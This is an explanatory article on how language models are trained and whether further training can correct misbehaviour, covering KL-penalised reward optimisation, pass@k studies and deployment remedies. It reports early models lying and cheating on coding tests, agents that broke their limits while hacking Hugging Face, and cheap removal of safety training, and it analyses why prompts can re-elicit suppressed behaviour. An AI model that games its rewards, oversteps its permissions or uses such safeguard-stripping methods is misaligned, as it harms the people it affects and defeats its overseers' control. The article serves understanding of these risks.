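# Can training fix a language model? What further training adds, what it corrects, and where other constraints are needed

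## How language models are trained and corrected after release

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. An agent is a model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, so that it can carry out tasks. Developers produce a model's behaviour by training, a procedure that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the output comes closer to what they want. When a model behaves badly after release, there is therefore no faulty line of code to delete, and one common response is to train the model further. Researchers disagree about how much that can achieve. Some expect better data and training objectives to correct most failures. Others think that training makes failures rarer without ruling them out, and that firm limits must come from software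 around the model or from a different kind of model.

### From predicting text to answering questions

The internal numbers are the model's weights: the strengths of the connections between simple processing units in a neural network. In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives an enormous quantity of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure checks the token that did come next. The penalty for a passage, called the loss, is

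loss = − Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

where the sum runs over the passage. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.10. With natural logarithms, that token adds 2.30 to the loss. The procedure works out which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, and nudges it slightly in that direction. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.12, the token's share of the loss falls to 2.12. Over a vast number of such steps the model picks up grammar, facts and styles of argument, because all of them help to predict text.

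Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers don't readily repeat pre-training to correct a single unwanted behaviour.

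Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When asked for the capital of France, the base version may continue with "(2 points)", as though the question came from an exam paper. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico compares the base and finished versions of a newer model, Ministral-3-8B. Given a message from someone overwhelmed at work, the base model continues the text, while the finished assistant replies to it.

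Post-training covers all changes to the weights after this point. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as above but trains the model on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good answers. This shifts the weights so that similar answers become more probable. CSET points to two weaknesses. The model learns to imitate the people who wrote the examples, including their errors, and developers can't mark an answer as especially bad with the standard method.

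Reinforcement learning supplies that missing signal by scoring answers the model writes itself and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In a simplified version of one common method, the model writes four answers to a maths problem and gets one right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Subtracting the average leaves +0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right answer and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. If all four answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

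Much depends on where the scores come from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers use those choices to train a second network, the reward model, which scores new answers automatically. According to a course at Aalto University, the answers people prefer are not necessarily correct. Some developers instead have an AI system compare the answers, following written principles. For mathematics and code, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that a program can match the final answer or run the code, so there is no learned scorer for the model to exploit. Training on checkable answers has become the standard way to improve reasoning, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), and has since spread to tasks where a grader works through a list of criteria.

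These stages usually change the same weights. A model's politeness and its knowledge of chemistry are not stored separately enough for a developer to change one and be sure of leaving the other alone, so every correction by training risks side effects.

### What a developer can do when a released model misbehaves

Developers can correct a deployed model in several ways, of which retraining is usually the slowest. The smallest change is to edit the system prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation, often out of the user's sight, to tell the model what role to play and what to avoid. Other remedies change the weights, the software around them, or access to the model.

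| Remedy | How fast it acts | Main cost | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | From the next conversation | Very little, but the model may not follow the new text | Whoever runs a copy writes their own |
| Roll back to an earlier version | As soon as the servers load the old weights | Users lose whatever the newer version did better | Copies of the faulty version stay in use |
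| Narrow an agent's permissions | As soon as the new settings go live | The agent can do less legitimate work | Whoever runs a copy sets its permissions |
| Add a filter on inputs or outputs | Fast for a simple rule, slower if the filter itself needs training | Extra computing, and some harmless requests blocked | Users can switch it off |
| Retrain | Slowest: new data, a training run, fresh tests | Staff, computing and possible side effects | The developer can publish a better version but cannot replace the old one |
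| Withdraw the model | As soon as the servers stop | Users lose the service | Existing copies keep working |

The speeds in the table depend on what each remedy has to change. A careful developer will also test a change before releasing it, and the testing can take longer than the change itself.

The remedies also differ in how much they depend on the model's behavior. A system prompt is additional input to the model, which can fail to follow it. Permissions are set outside the model, so an agent without access to the company's bank account cannot make a payment from it, whatever text it generates, unless the surrounding software has a flaw. Filters fall between the two because they run outside the model, but many are themselves trained networks that make errors.

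A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its ability to correct the model after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Developers generally cannot monitor the use of an open-weight model either, and users can easily disable any filter that comes with it.

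Further training can also remove a model's good behaviour. Casper and colleagues write that fine-tuning with enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the process burdensome. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes several cases in which it has not been very burdensome so far. One team stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing. Another team needed roughly one hundred examples. A third removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights private is not a complete defence, although the developer can shut such a service down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore recommends doing worst-case testing, including deliberate retraining for harm, before release.

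Whoever operates a copy of an open-weight model can still limit it. A hospital that runs one on its own servers, for example, can filter its outputs and restrict its permissions as strictly as any AI company could. But the original developer can no longer make a careless or hostile operator do the same.

### Two questions and three positions

Whether training can "fix" a model involves two questions. One is whether further training, called post-training, adds abilities, so that the model can solve problems the base model could not. Post-training clearly improves products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. These gains don't settle whether post-training creates new abilities or makes the model reliable at tasks it could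 already do occasionally.

The second question is whether training removes unwanted behaviour. One correct solution shows that a model can solve a problem, unless the answer was a lucky guess or memorised, but no number of well-behaved answers shows that it will never misbehave. According to CSET's explainer, current fine-tuning leaves harmful capabilities in place and stops the model from expressing them in most circumstances. A developer could therefore get a very good answer to the first question and a disappointing one to the second.

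On the second question, recent writers fall roughly into three camps.

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike makes the case for better training. Leike works at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend. He recalls that early models with heavy reinforcement learning lied and cheated on coding tests, which worried him. "Simple interventions" then proved "very effective". Modest amounts of new training data sharply reduced the problems, and successive models did better in automated audits, where one AI system tries to tempt another into misconduct and a third judges the result. Leike does not claim that this will carry over to systems whose work people can no longer understand. He calls that problem unsolved and hopes to train a model trustworthy enough to help solve it. His colleague Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment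 remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), agrees that most current models are "pretty well aligned", but says in the discussion below the essay that he expects the problem to become substantially harder. A reader there, Adrià, is more hopeful because developers can recover from many failures and learn from each, as engineers do when a bridge falls.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier wants the guarantees to come from outside the model. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, he argues that vendors can block each input that tricks a model into overriding its instructions once they discover it, but that the supply of new tricks is endless. He therefore thinks an ordering system at a drive-through restaurant should handle food orders and pass everything else to a manager. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports a similar weakness in training. In *An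 Alien Mind* (September 2026), he writes that rewarding aligned behaviour can be very effective in the average case but is brittle, because it depends on how much the training covered and how well the model generalises beyond it. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that their training in other settings should have taught them. Pachocki agrees with Schneier more about the problem than about the remedy. He proposes closer monitoring, more alignment research and a slower pace of development.

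The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says many developers layer safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring, so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. Training models to resist attacks had improved, but skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs the company AMI Labs, thinks the architecture itself must change. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he argues that developers can fine-tune a model on common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite and the training set always misses a long tail of rare ones. On those, he says, "you get nonsense". He would build systems around a world model, a component that predicts what state will follow from the present state and a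 possible action. Such a system could search for a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal, even in situations it had never met in training. In a talk transcribed in the Language Log blog post *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun asked for systems that are safe "by design not by fine-tuning". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises his view that this safety would come from guardrails built into the system's search.

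LeCun is less hostile to the other camps than this may suggest. In October 2026 he said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24. When Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about the year's incidents with agents, he blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the closed-off computing environments that should have contained the agents. This criticism of poor outside constraints is consistent with Schneier's position.

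### Three tests for a correction

Developers who say they have "fixed" a behaviour can mean several things. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates corrective training on three measures, using models that the researchers had deliberately taught to misbehave.

Suppression is the fall in how often the unwanted behaviour appears, measured straight after the corrective training. It is the easiest result to obtain and to overrate. A model that passes all 1,000 test prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 3,000 failures daily. This limit holds only if the test prompts resemble what users type, which is often the weakest part of the test.

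Durability is how well the suppression survives later training on other data. It matters because developers keep updating released models, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model. CSET notes that people sometimes remove the effects of earlier fine-tuning by accident.

Training a model to suppress one behaviour can also weaken its other abilities. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on suppression but be useless. Smaller losses are harder to spot, such as when a model stops cheating on test questions but makes more mistakes when it answers honestly. A developer who measures only the target behaviour will miss them.

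These measures can also be applied to the other remedies, with different results. A limit on permissions stays in force however much the model is retrained, because it does not depend on the weights. The third test measures its drawback, which is the work the agent can no longer do.

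## What the mathematics of fine-tuning allows and rules out

Some limits on training follow from its objective, before anyone runs an experiment. Reinforcement learning pulls a model towards answers that score well, but a developer usually wants the rest of the model's behaviour to stay as it was. The usual compromise is a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those it started with. For each request, the developer then looks for the model with the highest value of

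average reward − λ × KL(trained ‖ base)

The average is over the trained model's answers, and the reward r is the score of each answer. "Base" means the model before this round of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's trained probability to its base probability, averaged over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical. The developer chooses λ, a positive number that sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the base model. The larger λ is, the closer the trained model stays to the base model.

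This problem has an exact solution:

trained probability = base probability × exp(r/λ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Mathematicians call the result a tilted distribution because it shifts the old probabilities towards high-scoring answers without replacing them.

### Why the bad answer never quite disappears

Suppose the base model answers some request badly 10% of the time, a good answer gets a reward of 1, a bad one gets 0, and λ is 0.2. The formula multiplies the probability of good answers by exp(5) ≈ 148.4 and that of bad answers by exp(0) = 1. Before rescaling, this gives 0.9 × 148.4 ≈ 133.6 for good answers and 0.1 for bad ones, so the bad share is 0.1/133.7, or about 0.075%. Out of a million such requests, the model now gives about 750 bad answers instead of 100,000.

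That is a huge improvement, but the optimum still leaves some probability on bad answers. Moving a little more probability from bad answers to good ones always adds reward at the same rate, while the penalty for each such move rises without limit as bad answers become rarer. The two balance once the odds of a good answer have grown by a factor of exp(1/λ), here 148. Past that point, moving more probability would add more penalty than reward.

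If someone finds a prompt that would make the base model answer badly 99% of the time, the odds of a good answer start at 1 to 99. Training multiplies those odds by the same 148, which raises them to about 3 to 2, so the trained model still gives the bad answer about 40% of the time.

| λ | Factor on the odds of a good answer | Bad answers if the base rate is 10% | Bad answers if the base rate is 99% |
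|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.9% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.5% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.075% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.0005% | 0.45% |

Halving λ squares the factor, so a developer who can tolerate a small λ can make failures very rare. Running the same training twice, with the first result as the new base, has the same effect as halving λ.

The formula is also relevant to whether training adds abilities. With λ at 0.2 and rewards between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than 148 times as likely as it was before training. Training can make a correct proof the model's usual answer if the base model would write it once in a hundred attempts, but if the base model would write it once in a billion attempts, training can raise that rate to at most about one in seven million. This is one reason researchers measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, before and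 after training.

### How much reward there is to gain

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out the most that this kind of training can achieve. The best possible gain in average reward is exactly

λ × [KL(trained ‖ base) + KL(base ‖ trained)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which measures the gap between the two models in both directions. The proof starts by taking logarithms of the tilt formula, which gives each answer's reward as λ × log(trained/base) plus a constant. Subtracting the average reward over the base model's answers from the average over the trained model's answers cancels the constant. In the worked example, the two divergences are 0.101 and 0.395, which add up to 0.496. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.099, which matches the directly calculated rise in average reward, from 0.9 to 0.99925.

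A developer can estimate this gain before doing any training by sampling answers from the base model, scoring them, and weighting each one by exp(r/λ). The weighted average of the scores is the reward that an ideally trained model would get. In the Apple team's tests, fewer than a thousand samples per request were typically enough. A small λ required more, because a few rare, high-scoring answers then dominate the average, and a modest sample may not contain them.

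The team then compared real methods with the limit on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering prompts designed to draw out harmful text. The simplest method, best-of-N sampling, leaves the weights unchanged. It generates N answers to each request and keeps the one with the highest score. It came close to the limit throughout, for N up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, fell well short even after an extensive search for good settings. The models were small, with one billion and seven billion parameters, so the shortfall may differ for a leading developer's models. The 0.075% in the example assumes a perfect optimiser, and actual training may do considerably worse.

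Best-of-N requires more computation, since a service might have to generate a hundred answers for every one it delivers. It also can't reduce the failure rate to zero, because all N answers may be bad. For the prompt with a 99% base rate of bad answers, lowering the failure rate to 40% would take about 91 samples and a perfect scorer.

### When the score is wrong

The analysis so far assumes a correct reward, but real reward models make mistakes, and the exponential in the formula magnifies them. If the reward model overrates an answer, training multiplies that answer's probability by an extra factor of exp(error/λ). The result is called reward hacking, in which the model's score rises because training favors overrated answers, while its work gets no better or even gets worse.

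A small change to the example shows how far training can favor bad answers that the scorer overrates. Suppose 90% of base answers are good and score 1, and 9.9% are plainly bad and score 0. The remaining 0.1% are bad but impress the scorer, which gives them 1.5. At λ = 0.2, the impressive bad answers rise from 0.1% to 1.3% of the total. This is still an overall improvement, since the plainly bad answers have almost vanished. But the impressive bad answers make up 14% at λ = 0.1 and 96% at λ = 0.05. The average score rises each time λ falls, so a developer who watched only the score would think the training was going very well.

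A developer can therefore get the factor of 22,026 in the table above only if the scorer's errors are small compared with λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the general version, in which the damage grows as the errors get larger and as λ gets smaller. Sampling beforehand may not protect against this either, because a thousand base answers would contain none of the impressive bad ones about 37% of the time.

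One common remedy is to average the scores of several reward models. The team proves that the gap between the result and ideal training shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models, so quadrupling n halves the gap. But the proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average. If the people who compare answers share a taste for confident prose, every reward model trained on their choices will tend to favor it too, and averaging won't remove that bias.

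### Prompting a suppressed behaviour back

The prompt with the 99% base rate was an assumption. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that such prompts exist, under certain conditions. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

model = α × bad source + (1 − α) × good source

Here α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. A prompt shifts the weights because it is evidence about which source is producing the text. If the bad source is a hundred times more likely than the good one to produce a particular sentence, putting that sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad source by a hundred, and the model generates its next sentence using the new odds.

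The theorem needs α to be greater than zero, however small. The two sources must also stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence drawn from the bad source multiplies its odds by at least exp(β) on average, for some fixed β. Finally, the bad source must behave badly after every possible prompt. Given all this, some prompt brings the whole model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad source's guaranteed level of badness, on a scale from −1 to +1. The number of sentences it needs is at most

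[log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / β

With β = 5, at the low end of the range Wolf and colleagues estimate for Meta's Llama models, and ε = 0.1, four sentences are enough if the bad source has a weight of one in a million, and five if it has a weight of one in a billion. Training that makes the bad source a thousand times rarer therefore means the attacker needs about one more sentence.

Other defences are little more effective in this framework. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the conversation, increases the amount of text the attacker needs roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. The model's refusals during a conversation also mean the attacker has to write more. Best-of-N adds only log(N)/β sentences to the attack, which is less than two for N = 10,000.

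Nobody can extract the "bad source" from a real model, so the team built a substitute. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly, then fed its sentences to the original model as a prompt. The original's behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences, close to the three that the fitted curve predicted. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The estimated β was about five times higher in the reward-trained model than in the version without such training. The team conjectures that reward training makes unwanted behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

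The proof supports a narrower claim than the paper's abstract, which states that any behaviour with a finite probability can be triggered by some prompt. If a coding agent mistypes a file name once in ten thousand attempts, that failure has positive probability, but the agent may not contain a persistent source of such errors for a prompt to bring out. A model that behaved well after any amount of hostile text would fail at least one of the theorem's conditions, so the theorem leaves open whether training could produce such a model. It does rule out the common inference that a behaviour must be hard to elicit because it is rare in ordinary use.

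### Fine-tuning on examples, and what it overwrites

Standard supervised fine-tuning has no KL penalty, so the tilt formula does not apply to it. Its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the examples. If no example contains a bad answer, the loss is therefore lowest when the probability of a bad answer to the requests in the examples is zero. Training only approaches zero, because a language model's output layer gives every token a nonzero probability.

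Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how the share of acceptable answers, s, moves during such training. In simplified form, each small step changes it in proportion to

s(1 − s) × (drive + rebound)

The drive comes from the new examples and is positive when they resemble the model's acceptable answers more than its unacceptable ones. The rebound comes from the model's existing probabilities and pulls a mostly well-behaved model back towards misbehaviour. The factor in front is 0.25 when half the answers are acceptable but only about 0.001 when 99.9% are, so progress is slow when the developer is trying to remove the last failures.

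The rebound is stronger when the acceptable answers are alike. In the simplest case, its strength depends on the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. If every refusal opens with the same word, that sum is 1. With ten equally common openings it is 0.1, and the rebound is about a tenth as strong. This is one explanation of why later fine-tuning on unrelated data can undo safety training: the push towards good behaviour disappears while the rebound remains. Huang and colleagues also find that a second exposure to the good examples restores the behaviour faster than the first exposure produced it. Their derivation assumes that an update on one example affects other answers in much the same way throughout training, which is more plausible for a short run than a long one.

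*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses two ways to preserve a model's earlier safety training while teaching it a new task. One is to keep the loss on a set of safety examples below a ceiling during fine-tuning. How well this works depends on how similar those examples are to the original safety data, and on how much the safety data and the task data overlap in the requests they contain. The other is to keep the weights close to their old values, which depends on how sharply the safety loss rises around those values. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, also point to the similarity between the original safety data and the later data to explain lost safeguards.

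The word "fundamental" overstates what these theorems show. They are upper bounds, which limit how much a developer can lose but do not prove that some loss is unavoidable. The accompanying experiments used Llama-2-7B with Orca, a general instruction data set, in place of safety data, so they are better evidence that two sets of training examples compete than that safety itself conflicts with ability.

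Other experiments suggest that the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the method and the model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested SafeLoRA, a fine-tuning method designed to preserve safety. In two Llama models, it made answers safer but consistently lowered accuracy on the new task. In one Qwen model trained on science questions, both safety and accuracy got worse. *CLEAR* (Koyejo, 2026) reports a much better trade-off from freezing the original weights and adding a small set of safety weights. A gate uses the model's internal activity to set how strongly those weights act on each request. On a test of harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's compliance rate fell from 32.3% to 0.5%, and the model kept most of its usefulness. Its accuracy on school maths problems was up to 7.1 percentage points higher than after safety training applied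 equally to every request.

### How rare is rare enough

A rate of 0.5%, or even 0.075%, may be acceptable, depending on how much harm a failure does and who is asking. Few people would withdraw a summarising tool because 750 summaries in a million were clumsy, but the same rate would be alarming in an agent that transfers money. An attacker can also repeat a request. At a rate of 0.075%, a thousand attempts give a 53% chance of at least one bad answer. With the prompt that works 40% of the time, two attempts will probably produce one.

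The tilt formula leaves bad answers with some probability because the reward is finite. An infinitely bad score would remove them entirely, but no practical training run can use one. The objective also averages over a particular set of training requests, so the formula doesn't determine how the model will respond to a request unlike any of them. On such a request, the model may do better or worse than the 40% in the example.

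A filter outside the model can reduce the probability of an output to exactly zero for any prompt, but only if it recognises the output. If it catches 99% of the bad answers in the example, the 750 failures per million fall to seven or eight. An attacker will then look for the kinds it misses. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (2026), a study of clinical AI, fine-tuning raised a model's rate of safety violations by 13 to 38 percentage points, yet rule-based checks kept the final rate at or near zero. Fine-tuning had mostly broken the required format of the model's safety reports, which software can check exactly, and left its clinical reasoning intact. A well-formatted report with a plausible but wrong diagnosis would be much harder to catch.

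## Reinforcement learning on maths and physics problems

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers greatly raises a model's scores. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solves about 35% of the problems in MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition questions, with one attempt at each. After 150 steps of training it solves 74%. The model may have learned to solve problems it never could before, or it may now solve on the first attempt problems it used to solve once in ten or a hundred attempts. Users benefit either way, but in the second case training only makes the base model's existing abilities more reliable, and a developer who wants something the base model never does will need another method.

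### Why researchers allow hundreds of attempts

The usual way to tell the two apart is to compare pass@k before and after training. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, its chance of at least one correct answer in k is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the model's score on a benchmark is the average over all the problems. Take a test with just two. The base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%, so its pass@1 is 11%. Training raises the first figure to 90% but pushes the second down to zero, which gives a pass@1 of 45%. Now allow 256 attempts. The base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 99.4% chance on the second, so its pass@256 is 99.7%. The trained model is stuck at 50%. It looks four times as good on one attempt, yet it has lost a problem. Had training taught it to solve something the base model never solves, it would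 have stayed ahead however large k became.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k by sampling n answers, counting the c correct ones, and computing the chance that k answers drawn from those n include at least one correct answer. That chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, one correct answer in a sample of ten gives an estimated pass@5 of 50%.

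Results at large k, where a model gets many attempts at each problem, are also hard to interpret. Answers in AIME, an American contest that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the correct answer to a given problem 63% of the time. In this literature, "unsolvable" always means unsolved within some number of attempts, and a model that fails 256 times in a row may still solve the problem in as many as 1.2% of attempts, at 95% confidence.

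### The base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to mathematics, coding and questions about images. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks that range from school word problems to AIME. The trained models scored higher at k = 1. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than the trained model at k = 128.

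The team also followed Qwen2.5-7B through a single training run on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
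| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The trained model is slightly ahead on MATH500 at step 150, so the claim that base models always do better at large k is a little too strong. Still, most of the gain in pass@1 comes early, and further training adds little while pass@256 declines.

On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to its hardest school word problems, those it got right less than 5% of the time. Each model had solved 25 such problems, and the researchers found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's and 23 of the trained model's.

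According to the tilt formula, ideal training with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones makes correct answers more likely on every problem the base model can solve, so it should never lose a problem. The losses must therefore come from the way real training runs approximate the ideal. The KL penalty didn't cause them, since the run in the table had none. Adding a small penalty hardly changed pass@1 and made pass@128 much lower.

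Supervised fine-tuning gave a different result. DeepSeek had trained a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by its much stronger R1 model, a procedure called distillation. That copy beat the original at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the teacher model's solutions, even ones the student would hardly ever have sampled itself.

### Rewards from a coin toss

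If reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to carry much information. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) went as far as giving rewards at random. They used OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies saved at many points during its training.

One experiment compared two copies of a model, one saved at the end of ordinary pre-training and the other shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training it on selected, task-focused text. Both copies then trained on the same sampled answers with the same random rewards. The later copy's accuracy on simple arithmetic word problems rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, while the earlier copy's never exceeded 14%. Another experiment used strings of random tokens as the training questions. When an instruction to solve the maths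 problem came before each string, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

These are the best of 16 or 32 runs, and picking the best run by its test score requires the correct answers. The later copy's average gain in the first experiment was only 4.5 or 13.7 points, depending on which copy had written the sampled answers. Still, random rewards cannot teach arithmetic, so the ability behind an 80% score must have come from somewhere else. Some researchers suspect that the model had seen the test questions before, but that can't fully explain this result, because Mao and colleagues generated new ones. Others point to clipping, a safeguard in the training algorithm that may favour whatever the model already tends to do. Mao and colleagues think the state of the starting model matters more. Two copies of OLMo-2 with the same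 initial accuracy of 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs when the rewards were correct.

### Training for longer

The main early evidence on the other side is ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA. They argued that earlier training runs had been too short. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it for much longer, on logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. They kept a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference point to the current model. In the tilt formula, each reset makes the latest model the new base, so the limit on how far an answer's probability can rise is now measured from that model. They reported that the trained model solved problems its base could not solve however many attempts it was given, and that the gains were largest where the base had been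 weakest.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, later retested the released models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Across about 3,400 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that its base did. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version stayed ahead at every number of attempts shown, so ProRL's claim holds in some cases. More often, the base caught up when given more attempts. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first attempt and the base 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% and the base 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base 40%.

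Part of the base models' lead at such large k may be luck. Wu and colleagues found that a trained model's final answers vary much less from attempt to attempt, so a base model is right by chance more often because it gives more different answers. Luck can hardly explain the whole lead, though, given their comparison of two ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems. With 256 attempts per question on Minerva, the base model scored 63%, the version trained by reinforcement learning 55%, and the version fine-tuned on worked solutions 67%. With a single attempt, the reinforcement learning version scored higher than the fine-tuned one.

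### Finishing, reliability and reach

Most users make one attempt, so the gain at k = 1 is the one they notice. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), independent researcher Shan Yang studied what that gain consists of by comparing 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they were trained from. All of them write out long reasoning before they answer, and every test limits response length. A model that reaches the limit before answering scores zero, however good its reasoning was. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning could therefore come from shorter responses.

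Yang sampled eight answers per problem from each model and split the change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the part that comes from answering within the limit, and reliability the part that comes from being right more often once an answer arrives:

finishing = change in share finished × trained model's accuracy when finished

reliability = base model's share finished × change in accuracy when finished

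Suppose the base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, so it scores 48%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 85% of those right, so it scores 76.5%. Finishing more answers accounts for 25.5 points of the 28.5-point gain (0.30 × 0.85), and greater reliability accounts for the other 3 (0.60 × 0.05).

The remaining part, reach, covers problems on which the base model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong. Yang leaves these problems out of the other two calculations. Reach is the trained model's score on them minus the base model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong all eight times. Yang subtracts the second score because eight attempts is a small sample. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts will fail all eight 43% of the time, so each model will appear to solve a few problems that the other can't.

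At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the base models often ran out of tokens before finishing, and finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Yang then raised the base models' limit to 64,000 tokens on problems where the trained models had done better under the tighter limits. On the problems picked at 4,000 tokens, the base models' accuracy rose from 44% to 80%, above the 68% the trained models had scored. On those picked at 8,000, it rose from 38% to 59%, still below the trained models' 65%.

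For 16 of the 20 models, the training limits were generous enough that the base model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers. Reliability on physics rose in all 16, by 3.2 points on average, while the share of finished answers barely changed. Reach averaged 0.3 points on the main physics set and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and maths problems.

Yang also examined 144 cases in which a trained model solved a physics problem and its base model failed all eight attempts. The base model got 56 more attempts at 121 of them and solved 87. When Yang sampled both models again on the other 34, the difference disappeared in 22. In nine more, the base model's physics was right, but the checker rejected the form of its answer. The remaining three were physics that the trained model could do and the base model apparently could not. Yang read the 23 cases that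 had not been given extra attempts and found two more like this, for a total of five of the 144, or 3.5%.

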